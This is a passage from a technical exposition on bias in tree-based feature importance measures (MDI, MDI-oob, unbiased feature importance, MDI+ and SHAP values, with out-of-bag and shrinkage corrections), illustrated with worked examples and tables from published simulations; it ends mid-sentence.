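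MDI-oob needs no extra forests or permuted copies, and computing it takes about as long as predicting the OOB cases. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, their Python code took 3.8 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for growing the forest in compiled code. *Calculating MDI and MDI-oob with tree.interpreter* describes an R package that computes both scores from path contributions.

The formula has a small defect when the OOB cases don't divide between the children in the same proportions as the in-bag cases. Their contributions then don't sum to zero, so the average is not exactly a covariance, and it depends on how the response is coded. Suppose five of the ten OOB cases in the example go left and five go right. Their average contribution is +0.042. Coding the response as 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1 would not change the tree or its MDI, but it would raise the split's MDI-oob by 0.042.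 These errors largely cancel over many splits and trees. Subtracting the tree's mean response from every OOB response first would remove the dependence on coding.

### Unbiased feature importance

Zhou and Hooker (2019), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, found a similar correction independently. It is the unbiased feature importance (UFI) that Li and Melikechi compared with jittering. For a yes/no response, it replaces the Gini index of a node, 2p(1−p), with a mixture of the in-bag share p and the OOB share p′:

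$$H'(t)=1-p\,p'-(1-p)(1-p')=p+p'-2\,p\,p' .$$

H′ is the probability that a randomly chosen in-bag case and a randomly chosen OOB case from the node have different responses. UFI is computed like MDI, by summing the reductions in H′ with the numbers of in-bag cases as weights. In the example with reversed shares, H′ is 0.5 in the parent, 0.625 in the left child and 0.556 in the right child. The reduction is −0.083, which is twice C(t) because the Gini index is twice the variance.

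For a numeric response, Zhou and Hooker first considered the squared error of the OOB responses around the in-bag means, the usual way to test a tree's predictions. They rejected it because it over-corrects. The in-bag means fit the training cases too closely, so deep splits increase the error on new cases and noise features get negative scores. They therefore add the ordinary impurity reduction back in.

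They describe this as a workaround, since they saw no obvious way to combine in-bag and OOB cases in a single impurity for regression. But expanding the squares shows that it gives the same result as their classification score. If Δ is the in-bag reduction, the reduction in squared error around the in-bag means is

$$E(t)=2\,C(t)-\Delta(t),$$

so adding Δ leaves 2C(t). On noise, C averages zero, and E is therefore too low by exactly the amount by which MDI is too high.

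The table shows the example split under each method, on the variance scale. In every column, four OOB cases fall on one side of the split and six on the other. The last column shows the average if the feature is noise and half of all cases are positive.

| Method | OOB shares agree (0.75, 0.33) | OOB shares equal (0.50, 0.50) | OOB shares reversed (0.25, 0.67) | Average on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
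| OOB impurity | +0.042 | 0 | +0.042 | +0.025 |
| OOB impurity with n′/(n′ − 1) | +0.018 | −0.036 | +0.018 | 0 |
| Squared error around in-bag means | +0.042 | −0.042 | −0.125 | −0.042 |
| Product form C(t) | +0.042 | 0 | −0.042 | 0 |

Zhou and Hooker proved that a feature's expected UFI is zero if the response is independent of the feature in every box-shaped region of the feature space. Under this condition, the OOB responses have the same expected mean, m, in a node and in both of its children. The expected value of C is then m(w_L μ_L + w_R μ_R − μ_t), and the bracket is always zero because the weights come from the in-bag cases. MDI-oob uses the OOB proportions instead, so its bracket is only approximately zero. This may be why Zhou and Hooker object that MDI-oob reduces the bias without fully removing it.

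The condition is stricter than the definition of a noise feature, since a noise feature correlated with an informative one can fail it inside some nodes. H′ is also undefined for a child node that no OOB case reaches, so software that computes UFI needs a rule for such nodes.

In a version of the five-feature experiment with 1,000 cases, Zhou and Hooker varied the strength of the yes/no feature's effect. MDI ranked this feature first only when its correlation with a yes/no response was above 0.2, whereas UFI did so at 0.1, the weakest effect they tried. UFI scores for noise features were centred on zero, but they varied more for continuous features and for those with many categories, as AIR scores do.

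A harder simulation had ten features with different numbers of values. Only the yes/no feature was informative, and only weakly. With trees of depth 10, MDI ranked this feature last in all 100 repetitions, while UFI gave it an average rank of 1.6 for a numeric response and 1.7 for a yes/no response.

They also used census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, after adding a column of random numbers. MDI ranked the random column third and placed the survey weight, the number of people each respondent represents, among the top three features. UFI gave the random column a score near zero and ranked the survey weight last. In data on Boston house prices, where most features are continuous, both scores ranked the same two features highest, but MDI still placed a random column above several real features.

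### Penalized Gini impurity

Loecher proposed a family of scores that add a penalty when the in-bag and OOB shares in a node differ:

$$PG^{(\alpha,\lambda)}=\alpha\cdot 2p'(1-p')+(1-\alpha)\cdot 2p(1-p)+\lambda\,(p'-p)^2 .$$

The number α sets the balance between OOB and in-bag impurity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each choice gives a different importance score, and Loecher compared several of them by simulation. Algebra explains most of the results. The reduction in the penalty term is 2C − Δ − Δ′, so the reduction in the whole expression is

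$$(2\alpha-\lambda)\,\Delta'+(2-2\alpha-\lambda)\,\Delta+2\lambda\,C .$$

For noise features, C averages zero, while Δ and Δ′ are both positive on average. Δ and Δ′ both drop out only if λ = 2α and λ = 2 − 2α, which means α = 0.5 and λ = 1.

| α | λ | Reduction at a split | Score of noise features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2Δ′ | too high |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | ½Δ′ + ½Δ + C | too high |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2C | zero on average |
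| 1 | 1 | Δ′ − Δ + 2C | negative in Loecher's simulations |
| 1 | 2 | 4C − 2Δ | too low |

This agrees with Loecher's results on the RNA editing data, which included a shuffled copy of a folding energy. Of the three penalized versions Loecher compared on these data, only the one with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.5 still gave the shuffled copy a noticeable score. In the null case of the five-feature experiment, the version with α = 1 and λ = 1 gave noise features negative scores whose size depended on the number of categories.

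Loecher considers such negative scores an advantage because they widen the gap between informative features and noise. They did so in the power case, but the informative feature there has only two categories. A score that penalises features for having many possible splits replaces the bias towards high cardinality with a bias against it, so it will also penalise an informative feature that has many possible splits.

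The n′/(n′ − 1) correction removes all of the bias when α = 1 and λ = 0. The version with α = 0.5 and λ = 1 is already unbiased, and Loecher found that applying the correction made it biased, with rankings that depended on the number of categories.

For numeric responses, Loecher suggested using the squared error of OOB cases around the in-bag means, with no penalty term. Zhou and Hooker had rejected this score as an over-correction.

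### Which of these scores are the same?

Loecher later claimed two equivalences between the penalized family and the other corrections, one of which is that the version with α = 0.5 and λ = 1 is the same as UFI. This is correct because the penalized impurity for a yes/no response then simplifies to p + p′ − 2pp′.

The version with α = 1 and λ = 2 is not the same as MDI-oob, contrary to the other claim. It is twice the squared error around the in-bag means. If half of the OOB cases in each child of the example split are positive, the squared error gives −0.042 and MDI-oob gives zero.

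The mistake comes from a step in the proof of the covariance identity. Li and colleagues start with squared errors around the node means and turn them into products, which works because each mean is the average of the responses in its node. Loecher puts the OOB responses into the squared errors at the start of that proof, but the in-bag means are not the averages of the OOB responses, so the later steps no longer follow. Loecher's appendix also gives the product form as the formula for MDI-oob with a yes/no response.

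MDI-oob is therefore the counterpart of UFI and of the version with α = 0.5 and λ = 1. The scores differ only by a factor of two, which doesn't affect rankings, and in how they weight the child nodes when the in-bag and OOB proportions differ. UFI and MDI-oob gave similar results in Li and colleagues' tests, which supports this. Implementing MDI-oob from Loecher's formula would produce a score biased against features with many possible splits.

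### MDI as the R² of a regression

Agarwal, Kenney and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability*, replace MDI with a more flexible score called MDI+, which they first posted in 2023. It is based on the fact that a decision tree is also a linear regression. Each split becomes a column in a new data table, with the following value for each case:

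$$\psi(x)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{n_R/n_L} & \text{if the case goes left}\\ -\sqrt{n_L/n_R} & \text{if the case goes right}\\ 0 & \text{if the case never reaches the node.}\end{cases}$$

The column for the example split has the value 1.22 for the four cases on the left and −0.82 for the six on the right. It sums to zero and is uncorrelated with the columns of splits further down, because its value is constant within each child. An ordinary least-squares regression can therefore estimate each coefficient separately. The coefficient for this column is 0.204, and multiplying it by the column's values gives the path contributions, +0.25 and −0.167. Adding up all the columns, each multiplied by its coefficient, reproduces the tree's predictions.

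Agarwal and colleagues proved that a feature's MDI, divided by the variance of the response, equals the R² of a regression on that feature's columns alone. R² is the share of the variance a regression explains. If the example split is the whole tree, the noise feature has an R² of 0.042/0.25 = 0.17.

This makes the bias a form of overfitting. Adding a column to a regression never lowers its R² on the training data, even if the column contains random numbers. A tree grown until each of its n leaves holds one case has n − 1 columns, enough to fit any response perfectly. The features that the tree splits on most often have the most columns, so they tend to have the highest R². The usual remedies for an overfitted regression are to shrink the coefficients and to measure R² on held-out cases, and MDI+ does both.

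### MDI+

For each tree, MDI+ takes four steps:

1. Compute the split columns for all cases, in-bag and OOB, and add the original values of each feature that the tree splits on.
2. Fit a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, such as ridge regression. For a yes/no response, this can be a logistic regression.
3. For each feature, predict every case from that feature's columns alone, with the other columns set to their averages. The coefficients for each prediction come from a fit that leaves out the case in question.
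4. Compare the predictions with the responses, using R² or another measure of accuracy.

The feature's score is the average over the trees. An approximation makes it unnecessary to refit the regression for every case in step 3.

The ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients of splits in small nodes the most. For the original split columns, it multiplies the coefficient of a split on n_t cases by n_t/(n_t + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 10, a split on 100 cases keeps 91% of its coefficient and a split on two cases keeps 17%. These percentages are only approximate for MDI+, because including the original features and the OOB cases makes the columns correlated.

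A split that appears to predict well by chance can fail when each case is predicted only from the other cases in its child node. For the example split, this change lowers R² from +0.17 to −0.30.

However, when step 3 leaves a case out of the regression, it keeps the tree's existing splits. Those splits were chosen using about 63% of the cases, which may include that one, so the test is not fully independent of the training data. In MDI-oob and UFI, by contrast, the OOB responses had no part in growing the tree. Agarwal and colleagues could have used OOB cases in this step too, but found that leaving out one case at a time often worked better.

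Another version of the five-feature experiment tested the bias when only the yes/no feature was informative, explaining about a tenth of the variance in the response. It used between 50 and 1,000 cases, with 50 repetitions of each setting. MDI was the only score that failed to identify the informative feature. MDI+, MDI-oob, permutation importance and even SHAP values all identified it. The experiment shows that MDI+ avoids MDI's error in this setting, but not that it is better than simpler corrections.

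Another simulation had 100 features. Fifty of them, including all six informative ones, were correlated with one another. Correlated features can substitute for one another in a split, so the trees split less often on each of them and more often on uncorrelated noise features. When the correlations were strong and the informative features explained only 10% of the variance, MDI and SHAP values ranked the uncorrelated noise features above the informative ones, while MDI+, MDI-oob and permutation importance did not.

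MDI+ outperforms MDI-oob more clearly in stability. Agarwal and colleagues used the activity of 5,000 genes in 472 cancer cell lines to predict the response to each of 24 drugs, and repeated this on 32 random training sets. For 22 of the drugs, MDI+ had the fewest different genes in its top ten across the 32 runs. MDI-oob and permutation importance were much less stable than the other scores, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute to these two methods using fewer cases to measure importance.

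The gene MDM2 is a known predictor of response to the drug Nutlin-3. MDI+ ranked it 17th, MDI-oob 22nd and MDI 35th. But MDI+ describes the new regression model, not the original forest. The regression predicted better than the forest for 23 of the 24 drugs, which is a good reason to use it to learn about the genes. An analyst explaining the predictions of a forest already in use needs a score for that forest, such as MDI-oob or UFI.

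## Why are SHAP values on training data biased as well?

SHAP values also give credit to noise features, although their formula contains no responses. It needs only a fitted model, a case to explain and a way of averaging over unknown features, whereas MDI scores each split on the same responses that the tree used to choose it. SHAP values are biased because the fitted trees contain splits on noise features, and these splits change the predictions for any case, old or new. If the case is a training case, its own response has also helped to set the leaf means used to explain it.

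### Splits and leaf means

A formula in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* separates the two sources. In a single tree, the SHAP value of a feature k is a weighted sum of the leaf means:

$$\phi_k(x)=\sum_{\ell}a_{k\ell}(x)\,\mu_\ell ,$$

where μ_ℓ is the mean response in leaf ℓ. The weights a depend on the tree's splits, the case's feature values and the method of averaging over unknown features, but not on the leaf means. If the tree splits on feature k, the SHAP value is zero only when the weighted leaf means happen to cancel, whether or not the feature is informative.

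SHAP values depend on the training responses through the leaf means. In the example split on a noise feature, the left leaf has a mean of 0.75 from four cases and the right leaf a mean of 0.333 from six. For a case that goes left, the weights on these means are +0.6 and −0.6, so the SHAP value is 0.6·(0.75 − 0.333) = +0.25. If one of the three positive training cases on the left had been negative instead, the left mean would fall to 0.50 and that case's SHAP value to 0.10. Its own response accounts for 0.15 of the original 0.25. An OOB case on the left has a SHAP value of +0.25 whatever its response.

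This influence of the case's own response also explains the bias in MDI, which is the average of contribution times response. Take a noise split chosen without looking at the responses, with shares w_L and w_R of the cases going left and right. A case's own response has a weight of w_R/n_L in its contribution if the case goes left and w_L/n_R if it goes right. The other responses in the node are independent of the case's own, so they add nothing to the average. What remains is

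$$\frac{1}{n}\left(n_L\,\frac{w_R}{n_L}+n_R\,\frac{w_L}{n_R}\right)\sigma^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

the same chance reduction as before. For such a split, the bias in MDI comes entirely from each case's influence on its own contribution. When the tree searches for the best split, the responses also affect where it splits, which makes the bias larger.

### Averaging over trees

A forest averages SHAP values over its trees before the absolute value is taken, so positive and negative contributions from different trees can cancel. They cancel much more across trees that were not trained on the case.

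Suppose no feature is related to the response, half of the responses are positive, and trees are grown until every leaf is pure. By local accuracy, a case's SHAP values in a tree add up to the tree's prediction for that case minus the average prediction, which is about 0.5. A tree trained on the case predicts the case's own response, so the SHAP values add up to about +0.5 if the case is positive and about −0.5 if it is negative. In the other trees, the case lands in a leaf with another case's response, and the sum is as likely to be about +0.5 as about −0.5.

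Even when every feature is noise and each case has a true probability of 0.5 of being positive, SHAP values on training data can't all be near zero. About 63% of the trees used any given training case. For a positive case, those trees predict 1 and the others predict 0.5 on average, so the forest's average prediction is about 0.63·1 + 0.37·0.5 = 0.82. The SHAP values must add up to the difference between 0.82 and 0.5, which is 0.32. With five features, the average global SHAP importance on the training data is therefore at least 0.06 per feature, and growing more trees doesn't reduce it. For new cases, the forest's prediction is 0.5 on average, so there is no such minimum.

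Noise features still get nonzero SHAP values for new cases, because the trees share most of their training data. Suppose passengers 41 and 43 both survived. Many trees will train on both, and some of those trees will split on passenger ID so that passenger 42 is grouped with them. The ID will then tend to raise passenger 42's predicted chance of survival, even in trees that weren't trained on passenger 42.

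If the contributions in single trees have a standard deviation of τ and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over B trees is

$$\rho\,\tau^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\tau^2}{B}.$$

With τ = 0.2 and 184 OOB trees, the standard deviation of the average is 0.015 if the trees are independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between trees raises it to 0.065, and infinitely many trees would still leave 0.063. This remaining variation comes from the fitted model and affects OOB cases and new cases alike.

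Boosted trees are also prone to this bias. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) warns that SHAP values on training data inflate the scores of features that the model has memorised. Its experiments compute SHAP values on a separate set of cases that were not used to train the models, select them or measure their error.

### What absolute values hide

Global SHAP importance takes the absolute value of each SHAP value, which removes the sign. To see why the sign matters in the example split, suppose ten OOB cases divide four and six, like the in-bag cases, and half of the cases on each side are positive.

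| Average over ten cases | In-bag | OOB |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute contribution | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Contribution times response | 0.042 | 0 |

The OOB responses are not associated with the split. The average of contribution times response is therefore zero, because the two positive cases on the left add 0.5 in total and the three on the right subtract 0.5. The average absolute contribution is 0.2 for both groups, because it measures only how far the split moves the predictions, not whether it moves them in the right direction.

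For this single split, computing global SHAP importance on OOB cases instead of in-bag cases therefore does not reduce the bias. In a forest it helps, because OOB contributions cancel better across trees, but any remainder still counts as positive importance.

Scores that compare predictions with responses can avoid this bias. *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024) proposes Q-SHAP, which divides a model's R² among the features instead of dividing each prediction. In simulations with XGBoost where three of the 100 or 500 features were informative, Q-SHAP had almost no bias for the noise features. However, the noise features were all binary, so the simulations don't test the bias toward high-cardinality features.

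### Passenger IDs on the Titanic

Loecher predicted survival on the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, using a forest of 100 trees with two candidate features at each node. Passenger ID received a substantial score from MDI and from the absolute values of the path contributions, but not from permutation importance on OOB cases.

The ID also had a non-zero SHAP importance. Its SHAP values varied widely across passengers, so their average absolute value was large. For passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest effect on the predicted chance of survival, and ticket class had the smallest.

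An ID number could carry information, for instance if passengers had been numbered by cabin. To rule this out, Loecher shuffled the IDs among the passengers, which breaks any such link. The ID's path contributions remained large, and in a later check the spread of its SHAP values barely changed. The ID's importance therefore comes from its number of distinct values, not from any information about the passengers.

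Loecher's 2020 paper attributed the ID's SHAP importance to the mixture of in-bag and OOB cases, but found that computing SHAP values separately for the two groups was not a remedy. The later paper found that using only OOB cases helped but did not solve the problem. This is what one would expect from two sources of bias, because using OOB cases removes each passenger's influence on their own leaf means but leaves the splits on ID in the trees.

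The ID's spurious importance did disappear when Loecher multiplied the OOB SHAP values by the responses before averaging. The trees raised or lowered the OOB passengers' predictions according to their IDs, but these changes were unrelated to who survived.

### Why the bias is milder than in MDI

In the null case of the five-feature experiment, SHAP values favoured the continuous feature and the features with many categories, as MDI does. In the power case with 35% and 65% positives, MDI ranked the informative feature last, but SHAP values separated it from the noise moderately well in Loecher's 2020 simulations. The 2023 paper, which used 400 trees and 100 repetitions, describes the bias as less severe for SHAP values than for MDI but still strong enough to distort the ranking.

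A simulation with the 50-feature design of Li and colleagues puts numbers on the difference. Loecher reports the following average AUC for feature ranking over 100 repetitions:

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| MDI | 0.10 |
| Global SHAP importance, in-bag cases | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| Global SHAP importance, all training cases | 0.66 |
| Global SHAP importance, OOB cases | 0.73 |

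The improvement from 0.56 to 0.73 shows how much the in-bag cases distort the SHAP ranking. The remaining gap to a perfect 1 is harder to interpret, because both the spurious splits and the difficulty of detecting weak effects in a limited sample contribute to it.

MDI also uses only in-bag cases, yet its AUC was 0.10, far below the 0.56 for SHAP values computed on in-bag cases. This is probably because signed contributions can cancel out, unlike impurity reductions. Loecher makes this point about averaging across trees, but it also applies within a single tree. Suppose a case's path splits twice on the same noise feature, and the first split raises the prediction by 0.25 and the second lowers it by 0.20. The net path contribution is only +0.05, but both splits add to MDI.

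In the power case with 30% and 70% positives, X2's MDI of 0.04 is below the roughly 0.053 of each noise feature. A rough calculation suggests that X2 has a much better chance of ranking first with SHAP. If the forest fully captures X2's effect, X2's SHAP value is +0.2 or −0.2 for every case, so its global SHAP importance is 0.2. The noise features then have to account for the rest of each in-bag prediction, which averages 0.42 per case. Each case is in-bag for 63% of the trees, so each of the four noise features has an importance of at least about 0.07. Their actual importance will be higher, because the features' contributions to a single prediction often have opposite signs and taking absolute values prevents them from cancelling.

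### Weak effects and untuned forests

*Are SHAP Values Biased Towards High-Entropy Features?* (Baudeu, Wright and Loecher, 2023) reports that whether the bias matters in practice depends on the strength of the real effects. (A feature has high entropy if it has many distinct values or evenly balanced categories.) The paper's simulations used 100 cases with a numeric response and five features, similar to those of the five-feature experiment. In the null case, random forests and XGBoost both showed the usual preference for features with many values. The preference was the same with TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, an estimation method that works with any type of model, so the TreeSHAP algorithm is not the cause.

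They then gave the yes/no feature an effect and varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance explained by the true effect divided by the variance of the noise. The SHAP values of the random forest gave these results:

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Share of variance explained | Global SHAP importance of the informative feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | lowest of the five on average |
| 0.1 | 9% | clearly above the noise features, which still differ by cardinality |
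| 1 | 50% | highest in all 100 data sets |

An effect of 35% against 65% positives in the original experiment corresponds to a ratio of about 0.1. Baudeu and his co-authors are more reassuring about this range than Loecher was in a paper from the same year. The two simulations differ in their responses, and perhaps also in how the trees handle categories. Baudeu and colleagues numbered the categories from 1 up, and a tree that treats these codes as numbers has only 19 ways to split a feature with 20 categories, instead of the 524,287 it would have if the categories were unordered.

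They also argue that the bias comes partly from using forests that are too complex for the data. When they tuned the forest to minimise OOB error at signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 2, the best trees had a single split and could choose among all five features. With these settings and a ratio of 1, the noise features' SHAP importance fell to zero, and the informative feature's importance centred on its true value. Marked deviations appeared only at ratios below 0.08. Below 0.05, even a linear regression could not reliably detect the effect.

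When a tree can split on only two randomly drawn features out of five, the informative one is missing from 60% of the draws, and the tree then has to split on a noise feature. When all five are available and the effect is strong enough, the tree always splits on the informative feature and then stops.

However, this simulation is unusually favourable to tuning, because a tree with one split is the right model for a single yes/no effect. Modelling several effects or interactions requires deeper trees, which have more chances to split on noise.

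*Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo, 2021) provides a harder test, using XGBoost. The three researchers work for a company that sells Optimal Trees, a competing method. They simulated a numeric response that depended on three features, mainly a yes/no one, and added three continuous noise features. They tuned tree depth on validation data and repeated the experiment 2,000 times.

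With 5,000 cases, the three noise features each received about 6.6% of the total SHAP importance, or 20% together. This spurious importance remained despite a tuned depth and a strong effect (the signal-to-noise ratio was about 1.3). Doubling the standard deviation of the noise raised the three features' share to 32%. One of the informative features received 11.5%, barely more than the 10.7% of the highest-scoring noise feature. The yes/no feature always had the highest average importance.

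XGBoost's own importance score gave each noise feature only about 1%, a smaller share than SHAP did, probably largely because the two scores use different units. SHAP importance averages absolute changes in the prediction, while XGBoost's score is based on reductions in squared error. Each noise feature had about an eighth of the yes/no feature's SHAP importance, and squaring that ratio would give a sixty-fourth, or 1.6%. Shares of the total therefore can't be compared between the two scores to judge which is more biased, although each score's ranking is still meaningful.

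### Shuffled copies in real data

Baudeu and colleagues also tested forests with default settings on two real data sets, after adding a shuffled copy of every feature. The first data set covers risk factors for cervical cancer, and about 94% of the women in it are in the same class. Five of the ten features with the highest SHAP importance were shuffled copies. The highest-ranked copies were of age and years of hormonal contraceptive use, the two features with the most distinct values, and the copy of age ranked above age itself.

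A textbook on interpretable machine learning used the cervical cancer data to illustrate SHAP feature rankings. Baudeu and colleagues found that none of the settings they tried made the forest predict better than a model that gives every woman the average risk. The features may contain some information about cancer, but the forest didn't learn enough of it to support a ranking.

In the second data set, on Boston house prices, the ten highest-ranking features were all real. The features predict prices well, so the spurious contributions are small by comparison. The paper therefore recommends special care when a model predicts poorly on validation data, and suggests adding shuffled copies as a check.

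### Do these scores violate missingness?

SHAP values do not violate the missingness property when they give importance to uninformative features, although Loecher wrote in 2020 that they "clearly violate" it. The property is named for features that are absent from the input, and it concerns the model, not the response. Passenger ID is in the input, the trees split on it, and a different ID can lead to a different prediction, so missingness does not require its SHAP value to be zero.

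In some trees, a SHAP value of zero for the noise feature would even violate local accuracy, another of the three properties. Local accuracy requires the SHAP values to add up to the difference between the tree's prediction and the average prediction. If the example split is again the whole tree, the prediction on the left is 0.75 and the average is 0.50. The noise feature is the only feature in the tree, so its SHAP value there must be +0.25.

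The main text of Loecher's 2023 paper no longer makes the claim. It says only that SHAP values assign importance to uninformative features, and that this is a true effect if the aim is to understand the model. The scores are biased only when used to judge which features are related to the response in the population.

### Shapley values for information about the response

Shapley values do answer this question if the winnings are defined differently. In *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021) define the winnings of a set of features S as I(Y; S), the information that S carries about the response Y. With this definition, missingness requires a score of zero for a feature that adds no information about Y, whichever other features are known. Loecher expected SHAP values to have this property.

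MDI equals these Shapley values under the conditions of the earlier theorem by Louppe and colleagues, which include totally randomized trees and infinite data. If the trees instead choose the best of several candidate features at each node, irrelevant features still score zero with infinite data. But two features that carry the same information may score differently, and a feature's score can fall when it becomes more informative.

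Sutera and colleagues also divide MDI among individual cases. Their local MDI follows a case down each tree, as path contributions do, but records the change in impurity instead of the change in the mean:

$$\mathrm{MDI}(k,x)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{t\in \mathrm{path}_b(x),\;v(t)=k}\big[I(t)-I(\text{next node})\big].$$

Averaging the local scores over the cases used to grow the trees gives the ordinary MDI. In the example split, impurity falls from 0.25 to 0.1875 for the four cases on the left and to 0.222 for the six on the right. Each case on the left therefore has a local score of 0.0625 and each case on the right has 0.028, and the average over the ten cases is 0.042.

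Unlike MDI, a local score can be negative. If a case moves from a node with 10% positives to a child with 50%, the impurity rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the split's score for that case is −0.16. The split makes this case's outcome less certain, even if it helps to predict others.

Under the same conditions as before, local MDI scores are also Shapley values. The value of a set S is now the reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing this particular case's values for the features in S:

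$$v(S;x)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid S=x_S),$$

where H is the entropy. A feature that never changes the probability of any outcome for this case then has a local score of zero.

The guarantee fails in finite samples, as in the example, where the scores are positive on both sides of the noise split. Unlike the properties of MDI, which concern the response itself and hold only with infinite data, TreeSHAP's properties hold exactly in a sample of any size but concern the model's output.

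Local MDI, path contributions and SHAP values can be very similar in practice. With 1,000 randomized trees trained to recognise handwritten digits from 64 pixels, the average correlation between their absolute values was close to 1 for every pair. The features were all pixels with the same range of values, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the three scores treat features of different cardinality.

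*Local MDI+* (Liang and Rewolinski, 2025) extends MDI+ to individual cases. Its feature rankings for each case were more stable than those of existing methods when the model was refitted with different random seeds.

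## How can SHAP values be corrected?

Some corrections for SHAP values still explain every case, while others only rank the features. Most compare the trees with responses that were not used to grow them, as the OOB corrections for MDI do. The simplest correction changes only which cases the analyst explains.

### SHAP values on OOB or held-out cases

To get OOB SHAP values from a forest, run TreeSHAP on each tree separately. Then, for each training case, average only over the trees that did not use it:

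$$\phi^{\mathrm{oob}}_{k}(x_i)=\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{b\in B_i}\phi^{(b)}_{k}(x_i),$$

where B_i is the set of trees for which case i is out-of-bag. Li and colleagues suggested using OOB cases for SHAP in 2019, after a simulation in which its bias grew with the depth of the trees.

For a given case, OOB SHAP values add up to the OOB prediction minus the average prediction. For a training case, the OOB prediction can differ greatly from the whole forest's prediction. When the features are unrelated to the outcome and the trees are fully grown, the whole forest predicts about 0.82 for a positive training case, while the OOB trees predict about 0.5. For a new case the two predictions are the same, because no tree was trained on it.

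Boosted trees usually have no OOB cases, so the analyst has to hold some cases out of training. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* does this and also averages the SHAP values over several independently trained models. If two correlated features can stand in for each other, which one a model uses is somewhat arbitrary, and averaging evens out the differences between models. But if the models share their training cases, averaging can't remove a chance association that all of them have learned.

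This is also the bias that remains in OOB SHAP values. In the earlier example, where a noise feature's contributions had a correlation of 0.1 between trees, their average over infinitely many trees still had a standard deviation of 0.063. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the noise feature would have a global SHAP importance of 0.05, the same as a yes/no feature that shifts the chance of a positive response from 45% to 55%. The bias still favours noise features with many possible splits, such as passenger ID in Loecher's Titanic example.

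### Multiplying by the response

Absolute values hide whether a feature moves the predictions in the right direction. In the 2020 paper, Loecher therefore multiplied each SHAP value by the case's response before averaging. Subtracting the mean response first makes the result an exact covariance:

$$W_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\phi^{\mathrm{oob}}_{k}(x_i)\,(y_i-\bar y).$$

This is close to MDI-oob but uses SHAP values instead of path contributions. Without the subtraction, the score can depend on how the response is coded, as MDI-oob does.

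In the five-feature experiment, the informative feature X2 has 30% positives in one category and 70% in the other. If the forest has learned this effect perfectly, X2's SHAP values are −0.2 and +0.2. The covariance is then (0.7·0.2 − 0.3·0.2)/2 = 0.04, which equals the variance that X2 explains. A noise feature that is also independent of the other features scores zero on average, however much the trees use it.

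The features' scores add up to the covariance between the OOB predictions and the responses, because the SHAP values for each case add up to its prediction minus a constant. If the forest has learned nothing that applies to new cases, this total is close to zero. By contrast, the total global SHAP importance is positive whenever the predictions vary.

The weighting removed passenger ID's importance on the Titanic data. In the power case with 35% and 65% positives, it also separated X2 from the noise features much better than absolute SHAP values did. The covariance must be computed on OOB cases, because on in-bag cases it is positive even for noise, as it is in MDI.

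After this correction, SHAP values no longer explain individual predictions. For a single case, the product φ·y is zero when the response is coded 0 and equals the uncorrected SHAP value when it is coded 1. If the mean is first subtracted from y, a positive product means that the feature moved the prediction towards the actual outcome. This helps in judging the model afterwards, but a bank can't use it to explain a decision to a loan applicant, because nobody yet knows whether the applicant will repay.

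### Shrunken SHAP

In 2023, Loecher proposed a correction that keeps a value for every case. It compares the SHAP values from a forest that was trained on a case with those from a forest that was not:

1. Divide the data into two parts, A and B, and grow a separate forest on each.
2. For every case in B, compute in-sample SHAP values with forest B and out-of-sample SHAP values with forest A.
3. For each feature, fit a straight line through the origin that predicts the out-of-sample values from the in-sample ones.
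4. Multiply the feature's in-sample values by the slope of its line, β.

The slope for feature k is

$$\beta_k=\frac{\sum_i \phi^{\mathrm{in}}_{k}(x_i)\,\phi^{\mathrm{out}}_{k}(x_i)}{\sum_i \phi^{\mathrm{in}}_{k}(x_i)^2}.$$

If both forests learned the same effect, their SHAP values are similar and β is close to 1. If they fitted unrelated noise, the products in the numerator are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel and β is close to 0. MDI-oob relies on the same cancellation.

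Loecher illustrated the method with 240 cases from the five-feature design, where 25% of cases were positive in one category of X2 and 75% in the other. The in-sample SHAP values of X2 explained 91% of the variance in its out-of-sample SHAP values (R² = 0.91). For each of the four noise features, R² was 0.05 or less.

The slopes differ from these R² values. An R² of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If the out-of-sample values vary as much as the in-sample ones, the slope is also about 0.22, so the noise feature keeps about a fifth of its importance. If they vary half as much, it keeps about a tenth. Shrinking therefore reduces the importance of noise features but does not make it exactly zero.

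Growing two forests takes extra time, and each is trained on only part of the data, so Loecher also describes a single-forest version, which regresses each feature's OOB SHAP values on its in-bag ones. In simulations where X2 was uninformative, moderately informative or strongly informative, both versions shrank the SHAP values of noise features towards zero and left those of an informative X2 almost unchanged. The single-forest comparison is less independent, though, because the in-bag and OOB trees for a case share most of their other training cases. They can therefore fit the same chance pattern, which would raise the slope of a noise feature.

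On the Titanic data, the method mainly shrank the SHAP values of passenger ID and age. For passenger 42, the ID's contribution went from second largest to tiny, and the other contributions became less extreme. The predicted chance of survival stayed the same because Loecher also rescaled the values.

A slope can be negative if the two forests have learned opposite patterns. This is a strong sign of noise, but the global score takes absolute values, so a slope of −0.3 gives a feature as much importance as +0.3. Setting negative slopes to zero would avoid this.

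Another limitation is that every case gets the same slope. Suppose a feature really matters for 10% of cases, where its SHAP values are +0.3 or −0.3 in both forests. For the other 90% it is noise, with in-sample values of +0.1 or −0.1 and unrelated out-of-sample values. The slope is then

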